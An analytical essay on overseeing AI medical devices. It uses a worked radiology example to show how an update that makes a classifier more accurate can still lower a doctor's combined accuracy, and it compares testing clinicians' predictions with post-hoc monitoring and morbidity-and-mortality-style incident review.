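The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses on what manufacturers tell users. In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts define transparency as how clearly a manufacturer communicates a device's intended use, development, performance and, where available, logic. They also recommend notifying users of updates. These guiding principles are not binding.

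*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the FDA's separate procedure for updates. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, systems that continue to learn after sale do not need a new assessment for changes that the manufacturer planned and the original assessment covered.

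Neither FDA document appears to call for testing whether users can predict a device's outputs, before or after an update. A notice that accuracy has risen from 90% to 93% is useful, but a radiologist can't tell from it which outputs have changed.

### How a more accurate model can make a doctor less accurate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure whether an update preserves what users have come to rely on:

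compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose an old classifier is right on 90 of 100 X-rays and its replacement is right on 93. The replacement corrects eight of the old errors but makes five new ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

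Compatibility is 85/90, or 94%. This is barely better than chance, because the new version would still get about 93% of the formerly correct cases right if its seven errors were unrelated to the old version's ten.

Suppose a radiologist had learned which ten X-rays the old version got wrong. She accepted its labels on the other 90 and read those ten herself, getting eight right, so 98 of the 100 final diagnoses were correct. After the update, she still accepts the labels on the same 90 X-rays, but five of those labels are now wrong. She again gets eight of the other ten right, so her total falls to 93, although the classifier has improved. The update corrected eight of the classifier's old errors, but this doesn't help her because she doesn't look at its labels for those X-rays.

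Her forward simulation accuracy also falls, from all 100 labels with the old version to 87 with the new one, and she foresees two of the new version's seven errors. A radiologist who knew nothing about the classifier and always accepted its label would have gained three correct diagnoses from the update.

If the radiologist learned the new errors as thoroughly as the old ones, and read those seven X-rays with the same 80% accuracy, she would make between 98 and 99 correct diagnoses. So the update would help in the long run, but only if she finds out what changed. Real radiologists know much less about a classifier's errors than she does, and would probably lose less from the update.

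In experiments with people, Bansal and colleagues also found that an update that made an AI more accurate could make the person and the AI less accurate together. On three prediction tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a training penalty for each case that the new model gets wrong and the old one got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can leave the new model less accurate than it would otherwise be.

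The measure gives every lost case equal weight. Compatibility would be 94% whether an update caused five new false alarms on X-rays that a radiologist always checks or five missed pneumothoraces, although the missed cases would matter more. Some updates are also easier to learn than others. If a manufacturer only lowers the threshold, users can expect more false alarms but no new misses, whereas retraining the network can change labels in both directions.

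### The case for testing predictions

A forward simulation test would give a hospital direct evidence of what clinicians expect from the classifier, which Article 14 takes for granted. The hospital could repeat the test after an update, using X-rays on which the two versions differ. In the worked example, the 13 X-rays whose labels changed would quickly show who was still relying on the old version's strengths. The 2026 regulation also lets manufacturers test AI medical devices under real-world conditions, subject to safeguards, so manufacturers could collect clinicians' predictions before putting a device on the market.

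It would be hard to make every doctor pass an exam in predicting a classifier's errors, because the exam would need many errors and these can be rare. At the error rate for pneumothorax in Damar and Yaman's study, a hospital would need about 2,300 X-rays with matching CT scans to collect 20 errors. A radiologist who foresaw 12 of the 20 would score 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%, which is too wide to separate a good predictor from a poor one. The hospital would also have to find new cases after each major update.

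A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that doctors who foresee an AI's errors are better at rejecting them. Some classifiers may also make errors that no doctor could foresee, such as those caused by faint differences in image processing. Failing a radiologist for not foreseeing such errors would mean blaming her for a property of the software.

Testing the product makes more sense than testing individual doctors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires manufacturers to make oversight possible. A manufacturer could train a sample of radiologists with its own instructions and report how often they predicted the classifier's correct and wrong labels. If they foresaw almost none of the errors, hospitals would know not to rely on radiologists to anticipate failures, and could arrange second readings or follow-up scans instead. A sample of radiologists would also give a more precise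 result than one person's score, provided the test included enough different errors.

### The case for monitoring and incident review

Hospitals could instead focus on finding errors after they happen. If a hospital regularly compares a classifier's labels with later CT scans or biopsies, it can find mistakes that no one predicted, including those that the doctor and the classifier both made. It can also measure each new version's accuracy on its own patients. This approach doesn't depend on a theory of what doctors expect, but patients may be harmed before the hospital has enough cases to notice a problem.

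Overall figures also rarely explain why a particular patient received the wrong diagnosis. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose reviewing failures and near-misses one by one, as surgeons review deaths and complications, without blaming individuals. Staff would report what the AI received, what it produced, what a safe output would have been and what they did next. Investigators would then add technical details such as the software version and system logs. A panel would classify the event by its trigger, the mechanism of the failure, its effect on care and the action needed to prevent another.

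One example concerns methotrexate, a drug that can be very dangerous if a patient takes a weekly dose every day. Because the medication history was incomplete and a pill bottle from elsewhere suggested daily use, the AI accepted the wrong frequency and made an unsafe recommendation. The proposed remedies include an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. An advantage of looking at the whole process is that none of these remedies requires doctors to get better at predicting the AI.

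Two clinicians independently classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that the method works, because the clinicians appear, from their initials, to be two of the article's authors, and the cases were illustrations rather than incidents from a hospital's records. All five cases concern medication, and none involves an image classifier. Mui and colleagues call for trials in different institutions.

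A review also can't begin until someone notices a problem. If a radiologist and a classifier both miss a small pneumothorax, there may be nothing to report until the patient returns. Automatic comparison with later scans would help catch such misses, so reviews and automatic comparison work better together.

The proposed report form records what the AI should have produced, but not what the clinician expected. Adding a question about this would take little effort, though clinicians may misremember what they expected once they know the outcome. Suppose the classifier misses a pneumothorax at the top of a lung, and the radiologist reports that she didn't look closely there because it had always caught them before. If the software version shows that the manufacturer updated the classifier the week before, the panel can check whether the old version would have caught this one and, if so, warn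 her colleagues.
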